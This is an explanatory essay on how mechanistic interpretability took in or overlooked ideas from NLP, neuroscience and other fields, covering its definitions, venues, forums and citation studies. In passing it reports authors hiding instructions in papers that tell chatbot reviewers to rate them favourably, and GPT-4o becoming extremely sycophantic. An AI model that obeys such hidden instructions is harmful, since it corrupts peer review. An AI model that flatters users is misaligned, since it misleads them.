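# How mechanistic interpretability has used or overlooked ideas from other fields

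## Who is inside mechanistic interpretability, and who is outside?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, not a person, adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Engineers can read every weight, but they can't see from the numbers what rules the network follows, so mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those rules.

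The name "mechanistic interpretability" dates from about 2020. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years. Linguists, neuroscientists, physicists, cognitive scientists and statisticians had worked on similar problems before then, some for decades. Whether the field used what they knew depends partly on who belongs to it, and its members disagree about that.

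### A small example: the induction head

Most networks contain layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations vary with the input. Researchers often treat a layer's activations as a single point in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron.

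A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Sometimes a single neuron represents it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Because polysemantic neurons are common, researchers often model a feature as a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons.

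The best-known example in language models is the induction head. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose the text so far contains A, then B, and later A again. A sensible guess is that B comes next: after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the guess would be "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how a transformer, the standard design for language models, makes this guess. A transformer keeps a list of numbers (a vector) at each position in the text, and components called attention heads copy information from one position to another. The guess takes two heads in different layers:

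1. At the position of B, a "previous-token head" copies in information about the token just before. The vector there now represents "B, preceded by A".
2. At the second A, the induction head searches the earlier positions for one marked "preceded by A", and finds B.
3. The induction head copies B towards the output, which makes B a more probable next token.

One head cannot do this alone. An attention head scores a pair of positions using only the vectors at those two positions, and until an earlier head has acted, the vector at B contains nothing about A. Olsson and colleagues checked this by changing the architecture. Each position j offers a vector called a key, k, which heads use for matching. They replaced it with a blend of the current key and the one before:

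k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where training sets s somewhere between 0 and 1. The key at B can now carry information about A without help from a previous-token head. One-layer models normally gain little from a longer context. With the blended keys they made the same improvement that deeper models make.

In the same example, "preceded by A" is a feature. The two heads and the path between them form a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. If a probe trained on the vector at B could name the preceding token, the information would be present, but the model might not use it. To find out whether it does, a researcher needs an intervention, which means changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on the output.

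Olsson and colleagues ran models with individual attention heads removed, more than 50,000 times in all, to study in-context learning. They measured this as the model's advantage in predicting the 500th token of a text over the 50th. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all of that advantage came from induction heads. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those models, they relied mainly on the fact that induction heads form early in training, in the same short window in which in-context learning jumps. They called this evidence correlational and warned that something else forming in that window could explain the jump. The difference between observing a component and intervening on it matters a good deal in the argument over what "mechanistic" means.

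### A name to set against saliency maps

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles on computer vision that he and his colleagues published on the website Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Machine learning research at the time dealt mostly with images, and interpretability research mostly with saliency maps. In the 2020 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Saphra had earlier found more than three times as many papers citing the main computer vision conference as citing any computational linguistics conference.

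A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a network's answer. For a photograph of a dog, it might highlight the head, but it doesn't show what the network does with those pixels. Olah and colleagues traced this processing for dog heads in InceptionV1. The network has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to either. The researchers could read this circuit from the weights. For curve detectors, they also tested their reading by setting all the weights by hand, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

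By the late 2010s saliency maps had attracted much criticism, including evidence that some methods produced much the same picture whatever the network's weights were. Olah has said he wanted a new term because of this criticism. In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he recalled a senior colleague at Google Brain who dismissed all interpretability research because of saliency maps. He wanted such sceptics to see that he was doing something different and to give it a second look. He was recalling this years later, but *Zoom In* partly supports his account. Its contribution notes date his attempts to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" to 2018.

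The term began as a contrast with another method in computer vision. It was not a claim about earlier work on language, and the claims of novelty were modest. *Zoom In* proposed that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur across networks. It acknowledged that others had already suggested versions of the first and third claims. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later called Olah one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for opening the black box. He added that his view was coloured by what he had seen at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, where much of this work took place.

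### From images to language

In 2021 several of the researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analysed transformers with at most two layers and introduced induction heads. It also defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering the detailed computations of a transformer, much as a programmer might try to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify this as the first explicit definition of the term.

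Before mechanistic interpretability turned to language models, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were already studying them. They had published analyses of linguistic structure inside neural networks since about 2016. A dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018, and by 2020 the main computational linguistics conference had a track for such work. These researchers trained probes, studied attention heads, looked for individual neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax, and in some cases confirmed their findings by intervening on the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the circuits approach was new in computer vision, but that in language it continued an existing field under another name.

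Both of them had published in that existing field, so they were partly judging whether their own side came first. The 2021 paper only partly supports their verdict. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they followed the lead of earlier papers on attention heads. They discussed the academic debate over whether attention patterns explain anything, and referred readers to a review of "Bertology", the study of the language model BERT. They said their work differed mainly in its goal, since they wanted an end-to-end account of the computation and the earlier papers had described patterns. NLP researchers later complained that other papers from the new community ignored theirs. Those complaints need checking paper by paper, because they do not fit the first big paper on language well.

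### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024 the word "mechanistic" was so widely used that Saphra and Wiegreffe could distinguish four uses of it. Two describe what a piece of research does, and the other two describe who did it.

In its narrow technical meaning, "mechanistic" research must make a causal claim by discovering mechanisms inside the network that explain all or part of the route from input to output. The broad technical meaning covers any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow cultural meaning covers research from the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

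A single method can be classed as partly inside the field and partly outside it. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, finds where a language model stores a fact and then edits it. It finds the location with activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. Nanda's popular guide to the field, also from 2022, classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper, but classed ROME itself as not mechanistic. The guide gave no strict technical test. Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. The table compares ROME with an ordinary probe.

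| Meaning | What qualifies | ROME | A linguist's probe, with no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | A causal account of internal computation | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any description of a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the mechanistic interpretability community | No, by Nanda's guide | No |
| Broad cultural | Any AI interpretability research | Yes | Yes |

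Some researchers want a narrower technical test than any of these, requiring an explanation to trace the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that most of the early work in the field would fail this test, including the work on induction heads. A full account of how a model continues "A B A B A" would also have to explain how it recognises a repeating two-token pattern, and how attending to the right place leads it to predict B. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed another strict definition, which accepts only explanations that are causal, falsifiable, about the model itself, and about structures that really exist in it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the community still shares no formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

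### Sorting people instead of papers

In their history of the mechanistic and NLP interpretability communities, Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by lead author. They count lead authors as mechanistic if they entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or the AI alignment community associated with it. They count lead authors as NLP if they have close ties to the interpretability researchers at computational linguistics conferences.

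The core community of mechanistic interpretability can be defined as the researchers who entered through the circuits work of Olah and colleagues or through AI safety groups, together with their forums, laboratories and training programmes. This definition makes it possible to ask what the community took from others, because counting every study of a model's internals as mechanistic interpretability would leave almost no one outside the field.

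The rule has several weaknesses. It depends on people's networks and backgrounds, which a reader cannot check from the paper. It gives a mixed team a single label. It also sorts people into only two groups, so it has no place for a neuroscientist or statistician who belongs to neither. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas remarked in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". His description fits the rule, and the boundary moves because people change networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that the mechanistic label attracted students and grants, and that many NLP researchers had begun to use it for their own work.

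The core community now also uses the term more loosely. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and that its new scope included much work outside mechanistic interpretability. The team's working definition covers any use of model internals to understand or explain behaviour. A forum post for newcomers, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, advises them to remember when reading older texts that "mechanistic interpretability" used to mean what is now called "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. One commenter replied that it "seems perverse" to use the term for probes, which need not reveal any mechanism.

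Searching for the term "mechanistic interpretability" is also a poor way to find the work. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched publication databases for it in *Unboxing the Black Box*, they missed researchers who study networks' internals without using the term, and found papers from other sciences about mechanisms unrelated to neural networks.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of methods up to mid-2026, illustrates how widely the label "mechanistic interpretability" is now applied. It first requires mechanistic analysis to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening. By this test, a plain probe does not qualify until someone uses its result to intervene. Yet the survey's later formal definition asks only that researchers examine internal computations in relation to behaviour. The survey also gives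 a full section to training-data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to examples it learned from. Barez, Wu and colleagues say that this meets neither criterion, but they include it because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic work. They discuss causal abstraction, a formal test of whether a simple model predicts the effects of interventions on a detailed one, only briefly, although they call it arguably mechanistic. The survey's scope seems to depend at least as much on which kinds of work people in the field now combine as on the definition.

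The author list is as mixed as the contents. It includes Saphra, as well as Yanai Elazar and Hassan Sajjad, who had published on the internals of language models in computational linguistics venues.

Barez and colleagues also write that, from today's perspective, a lot of earlier work can count as part of the field's history. Their examples include Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 demonstration that networks learn interpretable distributed representations, and Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of how a small network's internal state moves as it reads a sentence word by word. This is reasonable as intellectual history, but it makes the field's isolation harder to assess, because an idea that the core community overlooked in 2022 can become part of the field's own heritage by 2026. To judge whether an idea came from outside, one has to use the field's boundary at the time the newer work appeared.

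### Borrowing, rediscovery and neglect

Mechanistic interpretability researchers can borrow, rediscover or neglect an outside idea. Borrowing means taking an idea from another field and citing its source. Rediscovery means arriving at an idea already published elsewhere without building on the earlier work. Neglect means not using a relevant outside result that was available. All three require dates that show the outside work came first, and a real match between the ideas. Citations and researchers' own statements then help to distinguish the three.

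Borrowing is the easiest to establish. *Zoom In* uses the term "circuit motif" for a pattern that recurs across circuits, credits it to systems biology, and names the two people who introduced one of its authors to it. The acknowledgements also thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing the team in 2019 about the use of tuning curves, a standard way to plot a neuron's response. An acknowledgement printed with the work is better evidence than a recollection years later, but few papers give this much detail.

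Rediscovery is harder to prove because it depends on what the authors had read, and when. Elhage and colleagues rewrote a small transformer as a sum of separate paths from input to output. They stated that most of their mathematical observations were not new, and that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same structure in an analysis of what transformers can express. A citation shows that authors knew of a work by the time they published, but not that they learned the idea from it. Elhage and colleagues may have found the earlier paper only after doing their own derivation, so rediscovery is likely here but not certain.

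For a real match, the ideas themselves must agree; a shared word or purpose is not enough. Barez and colleagues draw this distinction when they write that sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features, are "built directly on" older work in neuroscience and signal processing. They say only that recent studies of circuits "resonate with" work from the 1990s, in which researchers extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks. Both lines of work try to recover a mechanism from a trained network, but one recovers a state machine and the other a set of attention heads, so circuits are not a rediscovery of the earlier work.

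Often a finding is only partly new. Half of the induction circuit consists of attention heads that look at the previous token. Earlier studies had already reported such heads, and Olsson and colleagues cited some of these studies when they called the heads widely accepted. The account of how two heads in different layers work together was new. Despite their criticism, Saphra and Wiegreffe say this account went beyond existing work and excited NLP researchers.

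A claim of neglect needs the most evidence because it is about something that did not happen. A missing citation may mean that the authors had never heard of a result, that they knew it and judged it irrelevant, or that they used it without credit, which would be a different fault. Anyone claiming neglect therefore has to show that the result was public in time and that it applied to the problem. To show that the neglect did harm, they also have to identify a conclusion or method that would have been different had the authors used the result.

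## Where do its researchers publish, and how do outside ideas reach them?

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023, the core community shared most of its work on blogs and forums, on Slack and Discord, and at invitation-only workshops. Its members rarely used academic venues or arXiv, a public server where scientists post papers without waiting for peer review. NLP researchers published mainly at computational linguistics conferences, and many did not know that a second community was growing. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the core community may have mistaken the NLP researchers' absence from its forums for a lack of interest.

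### Company pages, forums and chat groups

Since 2021 Anthropic's interpretability researchers have published on their own website, in a series called the Transformer Circuits thread. They don't need a journal's approval, and they can include interactive material. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and readers of the web version can click on a feature to see a random sample of the text that activates it. Templeton and colleagues did not report the model's size and removed the units from some plots, citing safety and competition. Because the model is proprietary, outsiders could not repeat the experiment.

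A company's review process can also affect which papers get written. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, an anonymous former OpenAI employee said that the company's policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, not rigour. The employee said that people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This is one person's account of one company, and it is not specific to interpretability.

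LessWrong is a web forum about rationality, philosophy and AI, where newcomers can post. Its team also runs the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 and is much more selective. In its guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the team puts the Forum's membership at about 50 to 100 people. Members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. To join, even people who work on alignment professionally need several existing members to be excited about their work. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, an administrator explained that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people.

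Outsiders can still be read despite the membership rule, because a non-member's submission appears on LessWrong at once, and the AI Alignment Forum promises to decide within three days whether to carry it too. But the rule favours people who already write for LessWrong, since the team recommends posting there as the best path to membership. That puts off some academics, including one who, in the same discussion of membership standards, did not want an interpretability review to appear only on LessWrong because newcomers would take the site for a forum about rationality.

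Chat groups are faster than forums, but they keep a poor record. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that replies get lost inside a Discord server, that owners can delete threads and servers, and that useful corrections often reach only people who follow the right researchers. Invitation-only meetings are more restrictive, since an idea from statistics or neuroscience gets in only if an organiser knows somebody who works on it.

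Posting on arXiv makes work easier for academics to find and cite, but its moderators expect something that looks like a research paper. Forum users have disagreed about how much of an obstacle this is. Some said moderators had rejected forum posts converted into papers. Others replied that those posts had been converted in a hurry, and that plainly formatted papers from the alignment community had been accepted.

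### The academic route

Before 2018, many NLP researchers who studied the internals of language models struggled to find an audience. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that when the BlackboxNLP workshop began that year, it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). ACL's main conference added a track for this work in 2020. BlackboxNLP (2025) accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts from 99 submissions.

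A peer reviewer who knows of an earlier result from another field can require the authors to address it before publication, while a forum commenter can only point it out. Peer review does this only for fields that the reviewers know. Reviewers at a computational linguistics workshop will probably recognise a reinvented probe, but they could easily miss a reinvented method from statistics. BlackboxNLP's organisers try to widen the range by asking directly for work that draws on other fields. Their *Call for Papers* (2026) names psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as sources of inspiration, and lists adapting analysis techniques from neuroscience among its topics.

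### Why many researchers stayed away

Conferences are slow by the standards of AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might feel they have no time to spend writing.

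Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some members of the alignment community argued against publishing interpretability research because it might help others build more dangerous systems. Other members wanted more contact with academics.

ACL also used to bar authors from posting a preprint under their own names shortly before the submission deadline or during review. Researchers used to publishing a result the day they finished writing it had to wait months. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the policy discouraged these researchers, and note that ACL had changed it by 2024. The policy cannot explain much of the earlier isolation, though, because it applied only to ACL venues and the core community was avoiding most other conferences too.

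David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had urged people in the non-academic AI safety community to publish at machine learning conferences. Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, gives three reasons that they offered for not doing so:

1. Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
2. They did not know how to write machine learning papers.
3. They were too busy with other things, and nobody wanted to do it.

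This is what Krueger calls a "stylized recounting" of a few conversations. It is not a survey, and it covers AI safety in general. The first reason reveals the most about how ideas move between fields. Krueger answered that it left out people the researchers had never met, some of whom might have valuable expertise. For example, a researcher who doesn't know what neuroscientists have found won't know which of them to ask.

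He also offered the cynical explanation that researchers who do not publish build a "moat" around their work, since newcomers have to come to them and more skilled competitors stay away. Several commenters found this implausible. Anyone can read forum posts for free, and one commenter thought it more likely that people exaggerate the burden of academic writing because they find it boring.

The commenters disagreed more seriously about how writing conference papers affects research. One argued that it could halve the other work some researchers got done and change what they chose to study. Another replied that researchers can easily feel they are making progress on work that reviewers would find "duplicative of work you're unaware of". Both could be right. Researchers can estimate how many weeks a conference paper will take, but not how much time they would have saved by knowing about an earlier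 paper.

### What forums do better

Some researchers prefer publishing on a forum for reasons unrelated to deadlines. One commenter on Krueger's post had moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong and thought its structure far superior to a journal's. The commenter said that everyone can learn from experts' public discussion of a blog post, while their discussion of a journal submission stays private. In 2018, the Alignment Forum's founders also preferred a forum to a journal, because they wanted immediate publication, ratings from many readers and work that people could share with a link.

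Peer review in computer science also has problems that its own participants acknowledge. Reviewers do demanding work without pay, and the publication Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. The ICML conference has condemned this practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell chatbots to review them favourably.

The organisers of Alignment Journal, a planned peer-reviewed journal, write that existing venues lack suitable reviewers for some kinds of alignment research, including theoretical work on interpretability. They say forums avoid this problem but don't certify quality, and that forum readers' attention follows trends and hype. Old results from other fields seldom benefit from such trends. The organisers intend to pay reviewers and to publish a reviewer's guide with each accepted paper, explaining who the paper is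 for and what its caveats are.

Forum writers can reach other fields without journals if they work at it. One of Krueger's commenters, whose alignment research draws on neuroscience, had published no peer-reviewed papers from it but was confident that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas than if the same effort had gone into journal articles. Someone replied that this was unusually proactive, and that the median member of the community would do better to engage more in the same way. The weakness of this informal route is that it depends on individuals who seek out contact with other fields, though nobody in the exchange had figures.

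### How newcomers learn what to read

Mentors in a training programme pass on their reading as well as their methods. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) connects early-career researchers with mentors. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as a key entry point to interpretability, since 2021, for people from outside machine learning. Applications have risen about twentyfold over three years, according to Transformer, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

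Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular tutorials and guides often start their readings on language models with work from 2021 or 2022. A newcomer could therefore finish one without learning about earlier NLP work, and might later reinvent an old method without realizing it.

In the Alignment Forum's guide, its team recommended four introductory series of posts, and a comment below it shows how a short list can limit what newcomers read. A reader who arrived in late 2021 took the list literally and for a while knew of nothing else important to read. Another reader complained that the list contained nothing on interpretability. The first reader called their experience just one data point, but people new to a subject have little else to guide them.

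Much of the money for this training comes from donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Transformer reports that MATS and ARENA, another training programme, depend on a small, close-knit group of funders aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations. The largest, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI", a category much wider than interpretability. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's primary funder, which the article discloses, though it still criticises how close the funders and researchers are.

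Funders and companies influence which ideas catch on. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. That is a critic's opinion about motives, and it is harder to check than Saphra and Wiegreffe's related observation that work from Anthropic often becomes the community's focus. Anthropic's promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 prompted a burst of follow-up papers, although NLP researchers had been interested in sparse encodings for years. The community may overlook an outside idea for a long time and then adopt it quickly once a leading laboratory takes it up.

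Students have also drawn academics toward mechanistic interpretability. Professors need students, and Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, remarked in 2024 that people about to start a PhD were most excited about this field.

Some recent teaching tries to bring in outside knowledge. In spring 2026, Northeastern University ran a course in which each team combined a PhD student from another discipline, one or more computer science students and a mentor from David Bau's interpretability laboratory. The teams studied how language models encode concepts from the PhD student's field. According to the course page, interpretability research often neglects this area. Ideas have also travelled the other way. *Recent advances in interpretability of deep neural network models* (Lindsey, Alleman and colleagues, 2024) introduced neuroscientists to mechanistic interpretability through a keynote and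 a tutorial at a computational neuroscience conference in August 2024. Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic, and the other presenters came from three universities.

### The two communities start to meet

By 2023 the core mechanistic interpretability community was publishing more at general machine learning conferences, and NLP researchers were complaining openly that it ignored their work. Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, posted an appeal for mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to ACL venues. He argued that sharing conferences would help the field even if the two sides disagreed about methods. BlackboxNLP's organisers then invited some mechanistic interpretability researchers onto a panel at the 2023 workshop, where they discussed the divide. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Neel Nanda conceded there that his community's new effort to publish at conferences had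 not extended to specialised NLP venues.

The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at a major machine learning conference was held at ICML in 2024. Its organisers included Nanda and Mor Geva, an established NLP researcher. But Saphra and Wiegreffe also cite the workshop as evidence that the core community preferred creating new venues to joining BlackboxNLP. Both readings are fair, since the workshop brought NLP researchers and the core community together, but at a venue the core community had created.

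The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop began the same year, with David Bau and the physicist Max Tegmark as senior organisers. *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) invited both work in progress and previously published work, and asked only for an abstract of up to 500 words. The workshop's 2024 programme included a panel on AI safety with Krueger. By August 2026 the third meeting, at Boston University, had drawn more than 100 submissions and nearly 300 people.

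In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers called "Interpretability: the next 5 years" and invited participants to contribute short discussion papers. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, publicly posted a draft of his paper, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), before the meeting. He went through the objections he hears from colleagues and answered most of them. For instance, he replied to the objection that interpretability never improves models by saying that the discovery of induction heads had led to better versions of another kind of language model.

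Potts found the objection about safety the hardest to answer. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit or used one in the fix. Potts still expected interpretability to help with safety in the long run, but he advised the field to deepen its theory, study phenomena that people care about, produce more practical improvements to models, and "diversify away from AI safety". He hoped this would attract more colleagues, and he mentioned linguistics and cognitive science as fields where interpretability was already creating opportunities. Potts, a linguist, gave this advice at a meeting that two AI companies had organised, so at least one outside view reached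 its intended audience, though the companies chose whom to invite.

BlackboxNLP also moved towards the core community. Its *Shared Task* (2025) was a competition to find circuits and causal variables in language models, using a benchmark with "mechanistic interpretability" in its name. The organisers opened a Discord server for participants.

The main workshops of 2026 were larger and more varied. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed a third edition of the conference workshop, at ICML in Seoul, after the second drew over 600 people at NeurIPS in 2025. They built the programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. The organisers' call, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, welcomed work at any stage, and the workshop published no permanent proceedings, so authors could show early results and still publish them elsewhere.

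IPAM, a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, held *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026) from 31 August to 4 September. On the first day, Josh Batson of Anthropic asked for outside help. In *Interpretability* (2026), he said that his team had found many striking structures inside trained networks but lacked a strong theory of why they arise, and he presented concrete open problems.

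The organisers of the ninth BlackboxNLP, held with an NLP conference in Budapest, added a special track on reproducibility and reliability. The reference list for its Reproducibility Challenge includes both LessWrong posts and academic papers, so some forum results are now presented to academic readers as claims to test. Barez and colleagues also cite both kinds of source, but they colour their citations to show which works have been formally published.

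Older work has also begun to appear on arXiv. *Scaling Monosemanticity* was posted there in May 2026, two years after its web version and still dated 21 May 2024. Researchers had been citing and extending it since the summer of 2024, so the web version was clearly enough to reach people who followed Anthropic. The arXiv copy mainly helps other scholars, who can now find the paper through academic databases and cite a stable version.

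### A proposal for continuous review

At ACL's main conference in July 2026, Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Martian, proposed combining the strengths of forums and peer review. They began with a case where peer review had not been enough, in which two reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of the same behaviour in a small neural network. It took a third paper, which put both accounts into a common framework, to show that each was partly right and that the results could not be compared directly because the experimental methods differed.

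Lan and colleagues argue that the knowledge needed to sort out such cases often exists already, in replications, failed experiments and small corrections. Researchers leave these in chat messages and private correspondence because they are too slight for a paper and earn little credit. The proposal has three parts:

- **A shared platform.** Anyone could post a result, a criticism or a half-finished experiment, and others could continue it. The platform would record each contribution, so that checking other people's work could count towards a career. Lan and colleagues compare it to LessWrong with added functions.
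- **Guidelines that researchers can revise.** Someone might propose that every circuit study should run a certain test, and cite the experiments that support it. Others could object with evidence of their own. Auditors would consult the whole argument when they chose their standards.
- **A record of what each claim depends on.** If a later study refuted an assumption, the system would mark the claims that rest on it as doubtful and alert their followers. AI agents would help to trace the links, and people would check the agents' output.

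Lan and colleagues drew on two precedents from other fields for their plan, and they cite both. In 2001, biologists agreed on the minimum information that a report of a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, must contain so that others can interpret the results and repeat the experiment. Clinicians have a common scheme, GRADE, for rating the quality of medical evidence.

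Independent checking may be rare in the wider field of AI alignment. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. One person coded this pilot sample, and only two of the papers concerned mechanistic interpretability, so it provides little evidence about that field alone.

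The proposal's main weakness is that it needs a community it does not yet have. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no active users and have not settled who would govern the guidelines or how to enforce them. As on the forums the platform builds on, users could link a new claim to an old result from neuroscience or statistics only if one of them already knew that result.

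## What do citation counts and surveys show about isolation?

Much of the case that the core community ignored outside work rests on complaints, many of which NLP researchers posted on social media. A citation count would be better evidence, because it could show whether the core community cited other fields less often than nearby groups did. A search of arXiv found no such count for mechanistic interpretability. Existing studies measure the nearby groups: machine learning researchers, NLP researchers, and people who work on AI safety or AI ethics.

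### Why the count is hard to make

The count would first require a list of the field's work. Keyword searches miss some relevant papers and pick up work from other sciences, so Kowalska and Kwaśnicka concluded that the results would need careful selection by hand. That would be a big job, since Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gathered 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms for an AI system that proposes and runs experiments on the internals of other models.

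The list would also have to include forum posts and company web pages, where the core community published most of its early work. Citation databases such as Semantic Scholar mainly collect academic papers, whose reference lists software can match to other papers. Forum posts often have no reference list. Instead, the author links to earlier work in the text, or a reader mentions it in a comment, and the databases generally record neither.

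Citation databases can miss credit in both directions. If a LessWrong post from 2022 links to a probing paper from 2019, the paper's citation count usually stays the same. If an NLP researcher then takes an idea from the post, the database may have no entry for the post. Counts based on these databases would therefore tend to make the core community look more isolated than it was.

### How widely did other researchers read?

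A low rate of outside citation means little without a baseline. One comparison comes from the ICML papers of 2020, the year the term "mechanistic interpretability" appeared. *Against Monodomainism* (Saphra, 2021) found that 541 of them cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and only 169 cited ACL, even though the ACL search could also match several of its sister conferences. The same searches of papers from COLT, a learning theory conference, from 2017 onwards found 23 that cited CVPR and 13 that cited ACL.

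These numbers describe authors at general machine learning conferences, few of whom worked on interpretability. They do suggest that someone who came to language models from machine learning would have seen little language research. A text search can't show how many of those authors needed that research.

NLP research was also becoming more isolated from other fields. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) examined about 77,000 NLP papers and the 3.1 million citations in them. Their score for how widely the citations spread across 23 fields fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, its lowest ever, while most other fields had no such decline. NLP papers increasingly cited other NLP papers, and fewer papers acted as bridges between fields. Janvijay Singh and colleagues also found in 2023 that most of the papers NLP researchers cite are less than about five years old.

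By that standard, a language model researcher who overlooks a neuroscience result from the 1990s is much like the rest of NLP. NLP researchers had peer review throughout this period, so publishing on forums can't be the only reason researchers miss old work from other fields. But Wahle and colleagues' main score covers NLP as a whole, and interpretability researchers may read more widely than their colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that NLP interpretability researchers use linguistics and automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, more than the core community does.

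### Academic interpretability inside NLP

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of interpretability citations, and it covers the academic side. It started with 9,248 papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, then added the papers they cited and the papers that cited them, for a network of 185,384 papers. Of the starting papers, 477 were about "interpretability and analysis", a category much broader than mechanistic interpretability that includes work on how models behave during training and how robust they are.

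Mosbach and colleagues knew the subject of most of their starting papers because the conferences sort papers into subject tracks. For the rest of the network, they trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. When they checked 556 papers by hand, every paper the classifier had labelled as interpretability was correctly labelled, but it had found only 42% of the interpretability papers in the sample. A citation from an interpretability paper that the classifier missed would count as a citation from outside, so this error is not cautious for measuring isolation, although they regard it as cautious.

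Their second count avoids the problem by using only ACL and EMNLP papers whose track they knew. Of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers in this smaller network, 846 (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers, so most came from outside the subfield. The share of references that went to interpretability papers varied a lot between tracks. It was 11.2% in the track on large language models but only 1.3% in the track on sentiment analysis.

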